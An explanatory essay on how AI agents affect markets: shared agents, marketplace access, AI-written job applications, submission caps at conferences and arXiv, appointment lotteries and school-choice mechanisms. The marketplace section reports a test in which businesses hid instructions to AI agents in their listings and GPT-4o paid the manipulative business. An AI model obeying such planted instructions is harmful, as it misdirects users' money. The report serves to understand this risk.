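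They would also have to trust each other not to exaggerate. The researchers wrote the requests in these experiments, so no user exaggerated. In a real laboratory, if the shared agent ranks jobs by the consequences of delay, everyone has a reason to make their own deadline sound desperate. People with a good AI agent of their own could have it write the plea, and they would then compete to describe their need most persuasively instead of competing to grab the resource.

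Sharing an agent is harder still when users want opposite things. A buyer and a seller could both use one agent to find each other, but that agent would have to set the price, and each side would worry that it favoured the other. The company that runs the agent may also have its own interests, especially if it owns the marketplace.

### Who decides which agents may enter

LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes two kinds of shopping agent that Shahidi and colleagues distinguish. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform, like the shoes a bowling alley rents out. It is convenient and works well on that site, but it may never mention a competitor's better product. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user and works across many sites, if they allow it access.

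A marketplace can favour some sellers even when customers bring their own agents. If those agents accept the first proposal they receive, the marketplace can choose which seller wins by delivering that seller's messages a few seconds early. Kireyev makes a similar point about listing order, which controls 88% to 100% of bookings by the five models that strongly favour the first hotel listed.

Marketplaces also have legitimate reasons to screen outside agents. In Microsoft's tests, some businesses hid instructions to AI agents in their descriptions. GPT-4o sent all its payments to the manipulative business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. A marketplace could reasonably refuse agents that are so easy to hijack, but it should hold its own agent to the same standard.

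The leading legal dispute is between Amazon, which has its own assistant, Rufus, and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet assistant shops on Amazon for users. According to LaMontagne, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity's tool in March 2026 after Amazon alleged that the company had accessed its site without permission.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agent on 4 August. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology",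 according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so Perplexity's agent can keep shopping on Amazon for now. The ruling settled only the temporary ban, and the lawsuit itself was still continuing in August (Begeek, *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, 2026). Even if Perplexity ultimately wins on the hacking claim, Amazon would not necessarily have to give outside agents the same data and speed as Rufus.

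## Job applications, papers and music: many submissions competing for little attention

Amazon may want to keep outside agents off its site, but employers and conference organizers invite applications and papers from strangers, and their problem is finding time to read them all.

Readers have long used the effort behind a submission to decide whether it deserves a closer look. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can reveal ability. Suppose a good programmer can tailor a letter to a particular job in two minutes, while a weak one needs ten because they take longer to see what the job involves. If both would spend at most five minutes to improve their chance of getting the job, only the good programmer will write the letter. The employer can then use the letters to identify good programmers, even though a letter has no value in itself.

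An AI agent removes this difference by writing such a letter in seconds for either programmer. Both send one and can apply for many more jobs, so the employer gets more letters and learns less from each.

### Freelance jobs before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert tested this in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) using data from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that writes the letter for them.

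Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it addressed the particular job. Letters that workers had copied from their own earlier applications got no credit for tailoring. The site also recorded how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

In that period, letters worked much as Spence's theory predicts. The same worker wrote a better-tailored letter when they spent longer on it. The best letters were nearly four times as likely as the average one to win the job, and the workers who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

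| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average score for letters | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a better letter | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a better reputation | $28 | $46 |

"Better" means one standard deviation above the average. The later figures for letters and reputation start in March 2024. The share of applications that led to a hire fell by more than half. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the number of applications per job had more than doubled. Galdin says in Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that around 60 applications can arrive within a few minutes.

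Letters from the site's own tool scored 11.9 on average, a score that would have ranked among the best before ChatGPT. Among workers who used the tool, those who spent longer on an application sent slightly less tailored letters. A good letter no longer predicted a five-star rating.

The time a worker spent on the application still predicted one, but employers can't see that time. The site could show it to them, but workers' agents would soon learn to inflate it by leaving the page open.

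### Hiring without a useful letter

Galdin and Silbert also estimated whether employers now hire less able people, since these comparisons don't show that. They modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated it without cover letters. In that simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

The model estimates ability from how workers bid and how much effort they put into applications. Employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th, about what a typical job paid. Abler workers also tended to need higher pay, so they were less likely to be hired when employers had little except price to judge them by.

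Average pay fell by 5% in the simulation. Workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, even though they no longer had to spend time on letters. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower pay slightly more than made up for worse hires. Able and less able workers had more equal chances, but only because employers chose less accurately.

The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, because a better letter was still worth $15 in 2024. It also leaves out new ways of finding good workers, such as short paid trials. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site and also found that letters became less informative, but they found no evidence that wages or overall matching rates changed. Hiring could still have become less accurate, because employers can fill the same number of jobs with less suitable people.

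AI can also correct mistakes that employers used to make. An excellent programmer who writes poor English may have lost jobs to a mediocre one who writes well, and an agent that polishes both letters would help the better programmer. In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026), applicants' access to AI can either increase or reduce screening mistakes. Employers on Freelancer.com, though, had cared about tailored letters and given little weight to general writing quality, so AI had fewer mistakes of this kind to correct.

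Better letters may not help weak applicants much. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved these applicants' letters the most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. This would favor applicants who write well without AI, if they could prove they hadn't used it.

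### Falling back on reputation

As cover letters became less useful on Freelancer.com, employers gave more weight to reputation. The site calculates a reputation score mostly from past work and ratings, and uses it to rank the applications employers see. A freelancer can't build a reputation without first winning a job, so this shift favours people who have already won jobs.

However, newcomers, meaning people who had never won a job on the site, sent 21% of applications after ChatGPT, up from 13% before. Their share of the applications that employers probably considered also rose, from 8% to 15%. AI may have helped more newcomers apply, while the growing value of reputation made it harder for each of them to win a job.

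It is unclear how well reputation replaces the lost information. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. But workers with better reputations were more likely to earn five stars, both before and after ChatGPT, so employers have some reason to rely on reputation.

In ordinary hiring, employers might replace cover letters with a degree from a famous university or a recommendation from a current employee as a signal. Either would bring back advantages that have little to do with AI. The Freelancer.com data provide no evidence on referrals, because more than 99.9% of applications came from people who had never worked for the employer they were applying to. *Signaling in the Age of AI* warns that losing cover letters as a signal could do more harm in markets where employers have fewer credible alternatives.

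### When a work test stops working

Employers could ignore cover letters and set a test, such as a take-home programming task. *Performance Manipulation* shows when this fails, using a model in which contestants divide their effort between creative work, where ability makes them more productive, and routine work, where AI makes everyone more productive.

In a simplified example of how the gap closes, an hour of creative work adds 10 points to an able candidate's score and 6 to a weaker candidate's, and each candidate spends the whole hour on whatever adds more points.

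| Points from an hour of routine work | Able candidate's score | Weaker candidate's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4, with weak AI | 10 | 6 |
| 8, with better AI | 10 | 8 |
| 12, with strong AI | 12 | 12 |

With strong AI, the able candidate gives up creative work because routine work pays better, so the scores no longer show who is better.

The evidence for the model comes from nearly 1,500 programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. Able contestants used more creative techniques than others but about as many routine ones, and their results were about 4% better. These contests took place before ChatGPT, so they support the model's account of weak AI. Nobody has yet observed the predicted collapse in this data.

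The model implies that employers should set tests where creative work counts for more. Google, for example, is piloting interviews in which candidates use an AI assistant to fix faulty code, and interviewers assess how well they direct it and check its answers. The model also implies that top performers should get larger rewards, to make creative effort worthwhile. That would make selection more accurate but rewards more unequal.

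This advice works only if AI is much less useful for creative work than for routine work. But the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand them. An employer who sets a harder problem may therefore learn only which candidate has the better agent.

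### More papers than reviewers

STOC's website lists 1,665 submissions for the 2027 conference, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers even if each paper had only one reader.

Submissions to other venues have also grown quickly. By STOC's count, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

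ICLR's organisers note that much of the growth in machine-learning papers came as more people entered the field, before AI could do a substantial part of the research. But AI now lets someone who does not know the field produce what the organisers call "paper-shaped objects".

Sending more papers can also be an advantage in itself. Suppose 100 researchers compete for ten places with one paper each, and overworked reviewers choose more or less at random. Each researcher has a 10% chance. If one of them uses agents to send 50 papers, that person can expect more than three places, and everyone else's chance falls to about 7%. If all 100 send 50 papers, each can again expect a tenth of a place on average, but the reviewers have 5,000 papers to read instead of 100.

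A cap of five papers per researcher would limit the damage in both cases. If only one researcher submitted five, that person could expect about half a place, and the others would keep a chance of almost 10%. If everyone submitted five, reviewers would have 500 papers. Researchers gain less from sending weak papers when reviewers are more accurate, so a cap matters most when reviewers are too overwhelmed to judge well.

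### What the caps count

Several organisations have capped submissions. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, limited each principal investigator to six applications a year after finding that AI had helped some to submit more than 40 in a single round.

| Organisation | Limit | Whom it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 6 applications a year | Each principal investigator |
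| STOC 2027 | 5 papers | Every listed author |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers | Every listed author |
| ICLR 2027 | 1 paper if no author is qualified to review | Every author of such a paper |
| arXiv | 2 papers a month | The person who submits the paper |

A cap limits how much each person submits but not how many people submit, so a thousand newcomers could still send one AI-written paper each. STOC's committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or many more without new rules, and received 1,665 with the rules in place. The cap may have prevented a larger increase.

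ICLR's limit of 20 submissions per author affects hardly anyone. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than that the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. ICLR says it could have justified a much lower limit, but worried that this would hurt junior researchers in large groups. If a professor's name is on every paper from the group, a low limit forces the professor to choose which students may submit.

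arXiv avoids that problem by counting only the person who submits the paper. But this favours large groups, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, because co-authors can take turns. Ten colleagues can post 20 joint papers a month, while a researcher working alone can post two.

The rules can also interact. STOC required authors to submit every paper to arXiv by the conference's deadline of 2 November, and arXiv's limit began on 1 October. Someone working alone could have posted only four papers in time, two in October and two in early November, which is one short of STOC's limit of five. A member of a team could have asked a co-author to post the fifth.

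arXiv's submissions rose again in the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That doesn't prove the cap had no effect, since the number might otherwise have risen further. STOC's requirement may also have contributed. October's total was 1,789 above September's, and STOC's 1,665 papers had to be on arXiv by 2 November, though many authors would have posted theirs anyway.

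Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to how much time its moderators have. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may have more than two good papers a month, and even rejected submissions count towards arXiv's limit. The objection is strongest for a preprint server, because it doesn't have a fixed number of places to award. But somebody still has to check the papers, and Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

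### Newcomers and their sponsors

ICLR's one-paper limit is aimed at newcomers, as it applies to papers on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference. ICLR rejected a quarter of them without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee.

Those figures give ICLR some reason to treat the group differently, but the limit also applies to newcomers with several good papers. ICLR acknowledges that the limit may hold back established researchers from other fields and junior researchers whose good papers previously got poor reviews.

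The limit also gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified reviewer who did no work on the paper. ICLR calls such additions "gift authorships" and says it is watching for them. Newcomers in a well-known laboratory can easily find a senior colleague who qualifies, and often that colleague did work on the paper. A newcomer without such contacts has no honest way around the limit, so lacking the credential directly restricts how many papers they can submit.

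The 20-paper cap limits this trade by restricting how many times each senior researcher can lend their name, but a researcher with two real papers could still lend it to 18 others.

ICLR is also trying to equalize access to AI tools. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) announced free AI feedback for authors during one week in September, so that everyone could benefit from a capable model. When another conference offered the tool, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said it prompted them to run new experiments.

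If every paper improved equally, everyone's chances would stay the same, but readers would still gain from better experiments. The offer also helps people who would otherwise have had no good agent, provided they had a draft ready that week.

### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC wants a signal that AI cannot produce as easily, so it requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the paper. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to generate the presentation itself. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

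The video should work as a signal in Spence's sense, because authors who understand their results need less preparation to explain them. It also adds recording time for every paper, so someone with five papers has to record about two hours of talks, however quickly an agent wrote the papers.

A video is a weaker signal than a conversation, because an author could rehearse a script written by an agent without being able to answer a question about it. Live questions would be a better test but would take more of the reviewers' time. Even watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member.

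Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. STOC says production quality doesn't count, and authors can ask for exceptions to the rules. Still, the requirement is harder on people who are nervous on camera or less fluent in English. They are among the people AI writing tools had helped most.

STOC also removed anonymity, partly so that authors would take responsibility for their work. A reviewer with too many papers may now give well-known authors the benefit of the doubt, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers but publishes them after the decisions, even for rejected papers. This still makes authors answerable for what they submit, but gives reviewers less chance to favour people they know.

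### Charging for attention

A submission fee would discourage mass applications without requiring anyone to make a video. On Freelancer.com, the average winning bid after ChatGPT's release was $108, and each job drew about 63 applicants. The average application was worth at most about $1.70 in expected pay, before accounting for the time the work takes, so even a $1 fee would probably deter many applicants.

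An application fee would not necessarily deter the least able applicants. Suppose a freelancer with a strong reputation wins one application in 20, while an equally able newcomer wins one in 200. On a $108 job, the first can expect to earn an average of $5.40 per application and the second 54 cents. A $1 fee would deter only the newcomer. The fee is also a greater burden for someone in a poor country or without savings.

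Refunding the fee for any submission that meets a basic standard would help newcomers with good applications. Someone would still have to read each application to decide, but the fees from poor submissions could pay for that reading. A cap or a video would not raise that money.

### Music that nobody recommends

Music services can also accept a song without recommending it to listeners. The streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams.

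Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, people typically use bots to play songs and collect the royalties. Someone who can upload thousands of tracks can spread the fake plays across them, which makes the fraud harder to notice.

The low share of streams doesn't show how well the recommendation rule works, because new songs compete with decades of older music and most get few plays, whoever makes them. A fair test would compare plays of similar AI-generated tracks with and without recommendations. The figures also don't show whether listening has become more concentrated among a few human stars.

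Unlike a cap, Deezer's rule lets people upload as much as they like but reduces the reward, since a thousand tracks that the service never recommends may attract hardly more listeners than one. Deezer still has to pay to store and check the tracks, and the rule works only as long as Deezer can recognise AI-generated music.

If Deezer wrongly labelled songs as AI-generated, the mistakes would hurt unknown musicians most. A famous singer's fans would still search for a mislabelled song by name, but a newcomer might depend on recommendations to find any listeners, and would have trouble telling whether nobody was listening because of the label or because of the song.

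## Booking systems and school places: rules that leave a better agent little to gain

A consulate can see only so many visitors in a day, and online booking systems typically give appointments to whoever asks first, which favours people with fast bots. A lottery removes that advantage, provided each person enters only once. For school places, an assignment method called deferred acceptance also removes the advantage of a clever strategy.

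### How scalpers sell free appointments

Germany's foreign office asked economists for help after scalpers began selling free appointments at its consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai for up to $500 each. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019) describe the trade in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*. A scalper's bot watches the booking site and takes every slot as it appears, using fake names. The consulate checks names at the appointment, so when a customer pays, the scalper cancels the fake booking and the bot immediately rebooks the slot in the customer's real name. Slots the scalper fails to sell can go unused.

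The foreign office tried waiting before it put cancelled slots back on the site. This did little good, because a bot that checks the site all day still finds them first.

If every applicant had an equally fast agent, the scalper could no longer count on getting the slots. But applicants would then race each other, as high-frequency traders do, and the website would have to handle constant checks from thousands of agents.

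### Collecting requests and drawing lots

Hakimov and colleagues propose that the office collect requests over a set period, such as a day, and then assign slots by lottery. As in a batch auction for shares, people gain nothing by asking early in the period. Cancelled slots go into the next day's lottery.

Suppose 100 people each enter a draw for 40 slots, so each has a 40% chance. Someone who hires a scalper still has one request in their own name and the same 40% chance, so the scalper has nothing to sell. The scalper could enter thousands of invented names and win most of the slots, but couldn't pass them on to customers, because a cancelled slot goes to whoever wins the next draw.

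To stop scalping, a booking system has to remove the advantage of speed and prevent anyone from changing the name on a booking. If speed still mattered, customers would hire scalpers to book in the customers' names from the start. If winners could change the name, scalpers would enter the draw many times and sell the slots they won.

Hakimov and colleagues tested the idea on 240 people in Berlin, in groups of one scalper and five possible seekers. Each round had four slots, worth 50 to 100 points to each seeker. The scalper could pay 150 points to enter the market and set a price. The results below come from the last five rounds under each condition, when the players had some experience.

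| Booking rule | Seekers for the 4 slots | Scalpers who entered | Scalper's average profit | Seekers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 23 | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | below zero | 55 |
| Lottery | 5 | 20.5% | −23 | 69 |
| Lottery | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

In the rounds with five seekers, one had to miss out, so the researchers divided the seekers' gains by 0.8 to make them comparable.

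With five seekers, scalpers entered the lottery market 137 times in the experiment and profited only twice. Some tried to frighten seekers into buying by flooding the draw with fake names. In theory this threat can work, because a single purchase is enough to make the scalper stop, but one sale would rarely cover the cost of entering. A small deposit, refunded to people who turn up, would make the threat expensive to carry out. The same deposit would not stop scalping under first come, first served when demand is high, because scalpers would add its expected cost to their price.

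The experiment is good evidence that people understand the incentives, but it does not test identity checks, because the software made it impossible to change the name on a slot.

A lottery also has a drawback. When seekers outnumbered slots in the laboratory, the lottery and the system with a scalper both filled about 90% of them, but the scalper's slots tended to go to people who valued them more. This is a weak argument for scalping, because outside the laboratory a high price also selects people with more money. The result does suggest that an office should handle urgent cases separately.

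A person with a 40% chance in each daily draw would need two and a half draws on average to succeed. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving people an extra ticket for each round they have waited. If the office also entered unsuccessful requests in the next draw automatically, nobody would need an agent to re-enter them.

### One entry per person

Suppose a person competes with 100 others for a single slot. If everyone holds one ticket, the person's chance is 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the person has 50 agents that each enter once, the person holds 50 of the 150 tickets and has a 33% chance, while each rival's chance falls from 1% to 0.7%. If everyone sends 50 agents, the odds are even again and the office has 5,050 entries to process.

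A limit of one entry per person makes the other 49 agents useless, much as a cap on papers limits what a prolific author gains from AI. The limit works only if the office can enforce it. If the office checks names only at the appointment, nobody can use a slot won under an invented name, but invented names can still take slots from real people. Checking passport numbers when people enter the draw would prevent that too.

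Tickets for concerts and matches are harder to protect. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that the lottery is unlikely to work where checking identity at the door is too burdensome. A scalper could then enter under many names and sell any tickets they won. Even without bots, a fan who also entered under nine friends' names would have a 9% chance of winning a single ticket against 100 rivals, instead of 1%.

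The United States has tried to deter ticket bots with the BOTS Act of 2016, which forbids people to get around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the law in January 2021, accusing three New York ticket brokers of using ticket-buying software and hundreds of fictitious accounts. The settlements set penalties of about $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. Such a law makes bots riskier to use, but anyone who escapes detection can still profit from them.

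Strict identity rules also cause problems for honest people. Someone who falls ill can't give a named booking to a relative. A passport office can't demand a valid passport from someone replacing a lost one, and refugees may have no papers that a consulate accepts. The office could accept a phone number instead, but a scalper can collect many of them. Letting people without papers register in person would be safer, though it takes staff time and brings back some of the queues that online booking was meant to end.

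### How an honest family loses a school place

Entering a lottery for identical slots takes no strategy, but school places differ, so families have to rank them. According to *Credibility in school choice* (2026), cities most often use either the Boston mechanism or deferred acceptance to assign places from these rankings.

Under the Boston mechanism, each school first considers only the children who ranked it first. If there are more children than places, it chooses by priority, which may depend on where a child lives or whether a sibling attends. These places are final. Schools with places left then consider children who ranked them second, and so on.

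Suppose Oak, Elm and Ash have one place each, and Anna, Ben and Cara all prefer Oak to Elm and Elm to Ash. The order of priority is Ben, Anna, Cara at Oak and Anna, Cara, Ben at Elm. If all three families rank honestly, Ben gets Oak in the first round. Anna and Cara then try for Elm, and Anna gets it because she has priority.

Suppose Cara's family sees that she has no chance at Oak and puts Elm first. In the first round, Elm gives Cara its only place, while Anna loses to Ben at Oak. Anna ends up at Ash, although she had priority over Cara at Elm.

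Boston's own school guide advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance of their "first choice", as Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) point out in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*. A parents' group of about 180 members met to discuss such tactics, but many other families did not use them. Nearly 20% of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices, and 27% of those students got none of the schools they listed.

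### Why honesty is safe under deferred acceptance

In student-proposing deferred acceptance, each child applies to their first choice, and schools accept children only provisionally. Rejected children apply to their next choice. Each school then compares its new applicants with the children it has provisionally accepted and keeps those with the highest priority, regardless of how those children ranked the school. Places become final when no school rejects anyone.

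If Cara puts Elm first under this rule, Elm holds her in the first round. Oak rejects Anna, who applies to Elm and displaces Cara. Oak then rejects Cara, and she goes to Ash, as she would have with an honest list.

| | All rank honestly | Cara puts Elm first |
|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | Ben Oak, Anna Elm, Cara Ash | Ben Oak, Cara Elm, Anna Ash |
| Deferred acceptance | Ben Oak, Anna Elm, Cara Ash | Ben Oak, Anna Elm, Cara Ash |

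The method is strategy-proof for families, meaning no family can gain by misreporting what it wants. This is mainly because a rejection from one school doesn't put a child at a disadvantage at the next. A child rejected by their first choice is considered at their second with the same priority as if they had applied there first.

Trying for a first choice can set off a chain of rejections that makes the second choice harder to get. Say Dan applies to Oak and displaces Eve. Eve then applies to Elm and displaces Finn, who applies to Oak and displaces Dan. When Dan now applies to Elm, he competes with Eve, who has higher priority there than Finn. Skipping Oak would not have helped him. If he had gone straight to Elm and displaced Finn, Finn would have displaced Eve at Oak, and Eve would have applied to Elm, where Dan would still have had to compete with her.

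Dubins and Freedman in 1981 and Roth in 1982 proved that this holds in general. The guarantee holds only if families can list as many schools as they like. Boston's old system allowed only five, so a family with six acceptable schools would have to choose one to leave out.

### Who gained from the old rule

Boston replaced its school assignment mechanism with deferred acceptance in 2005, partly to protect parents who did not strategize or did so badly. Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, modelled a city in which some families rank schools honestly and others submit the best list they can, given what everyone else does. Under the old Boston mechanism, honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones at every school except their first choice.

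Strategic families do at least as well under the old rule as under deferred acceptance, provided they settle on the outcome that suits them best. Not all honest families lose under the old rule, because one honest child can take a place from another by ranking the school higher. An honest family that learns to strategize does at least as well as before, while families who were already strategizing do the same or worse.

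This may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the reform. At a public hearing, the leader told officials, "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources", so that parents could make informed choices. A free AI adviser for every family would be a modern version of that proposal.

### Would an adviser for every family do as well?

In the example, Anna's adviser would tell her to put Elm first, and she would get the place by priority. More generally, if priorities have no ties and every family strategizes well, earlier theory predicts that no family does better under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. In that case, advising every family could at best match what deferred acceptance achieves without advice.

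Real schools have many ties, which they break by lottery, and this gives the Boston mechanism a stronger defence. Suppose three children have equal priority at three schools with one place each. Each child values Oak at 10 points and Ash at nothing. Two of them value Elm at 1 point, and the third values it at 9. Under deferred acceptance with honest lists, each child has a one-third chance of each school, worth 3.7 points on average to the first two and 6.3 to the third. Under the Boston mechanism, the third child can put Elm first and be sure of 9 points. The other two then each have an even chance of Oak, worth 5 points. All three are better off because the third family can give up its chance at Oak for a certain place at Elm, which it values almost as much.

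Honest families can also do well under the old rule. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2018) shows that when ties are common, strategic families may avoid a school they know honest families will rank first. The field studies it reviews had mixed results. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona, honest and strategic families both gained from the Boston mechanism, but strategic families gained more. In one Beijing neighbourhood, honest families did relatively better, and in Amsterdam, students would have been better off under deferred acceptance.

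So the old rule with good advice could beat deferred acceptance in some cities. But an adviser must predict what other families will do, and a more accurate adviser would still give its users an edge. If many families use the same adviser, its advice can also become wrong because they follow it. Say Elm has 100 places and 80 families put it first last year. If the adviser calls Elm safe and 160 families put it first this year as a result, 60 of them won't get a place there, and their second choices may already be full.

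Many applicants to Chinese universities already use AI for advice. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) lists Chinese college admissions among the systems that use the Boston mechanism or a variant. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people used Baidu's AI application assistant on a single day in 2025, while some private consultants charge thousands of yuan or more. Zhang's *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (2026) quotes a market research estimate that 78% of candidates use AI to search for universities or plan applications.

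Free tools probably help families who could not have afforded a consultant. But Chinese education experts have warned that relying too heavily on these tools could produce a surge of similar applications, according to CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026). The usage figures don't show whether poorer students now get better places.

### Language models as applicants

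In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash apply for places in markets with five applicants and five places. Every agent knew everyone's preferences. Under deferred acceptance, about 95% of the agents' rankings were honest, compared with about 55% in an earlier experiment with people. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents often misreported their preferences, and some gained at others' expense.

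If families generally switched to AI advisers, deferred acceptance could therefore work more as its designers intended, while the Boston mechanism could become more of a contest. Real families know much less about their rivals, though, so misreporting would be harder to get right. The study also used only one model in each market, so it can't show how much a better adviser gains over a weaker one.

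Agents do not always recognise a strategy-proof rule. Under top trading cycles, another such method, in which children in effect swap their priorities, Gemini's rankings were mostly honest only 70% to 90% of the time. An agent that misreports under this method can leave its user with a worse school place.

Weaker models may need only a better explanation of the rules to rank schools correctly. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on deferred acceptance with four schools. On average the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order, or about one pair in every four lists. When the instructions added that a rejection only redirects an application, the error fell to 0.2%. Prompts to plan ahead or think about rivals made the models do worse overall. A school district could give every family's agent this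 explanation for free, whereas a useful forecast of other families' choices would lose value as more people acted on it.

### What an honest ranking cannot fix

Deferred acceptance assigns places using the lists that families submit. A family that has never heard of a suitable school can't rank it, and one that misjudges a school may rank it too high. A good adviser therefore still helps, and a public one would help most where parents have little time to visit schools. But if every family learns that a school is excellent, it still has the same number of places, and priority rules decide who gets them.

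Families also have to trust the authority to follow its own rule. *Credibility in school choice* notes that students tend to see little beyond their own assignment, which makes it hard to check whether the authority has done so.

A child's priority at a school can matter far more than advice on how to rank schools. Boston reserved half the places at most schools for children who lived nearby, which meant within a mile for elementary schools. Suppose a school has 100 places, and 60 local children and 240 others all rank it first. Ignoring sibling priority, local children fill the 50 reserved places, and the remaining 10 compete with the 240 others for the other 50. A local child therefore has a more than 80% chance of a place, while any other child has a chance of about 20%. An adviser can't close that gap by changing how a family ranks schools, but could help parents with enough money find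 a flat inside the zone.
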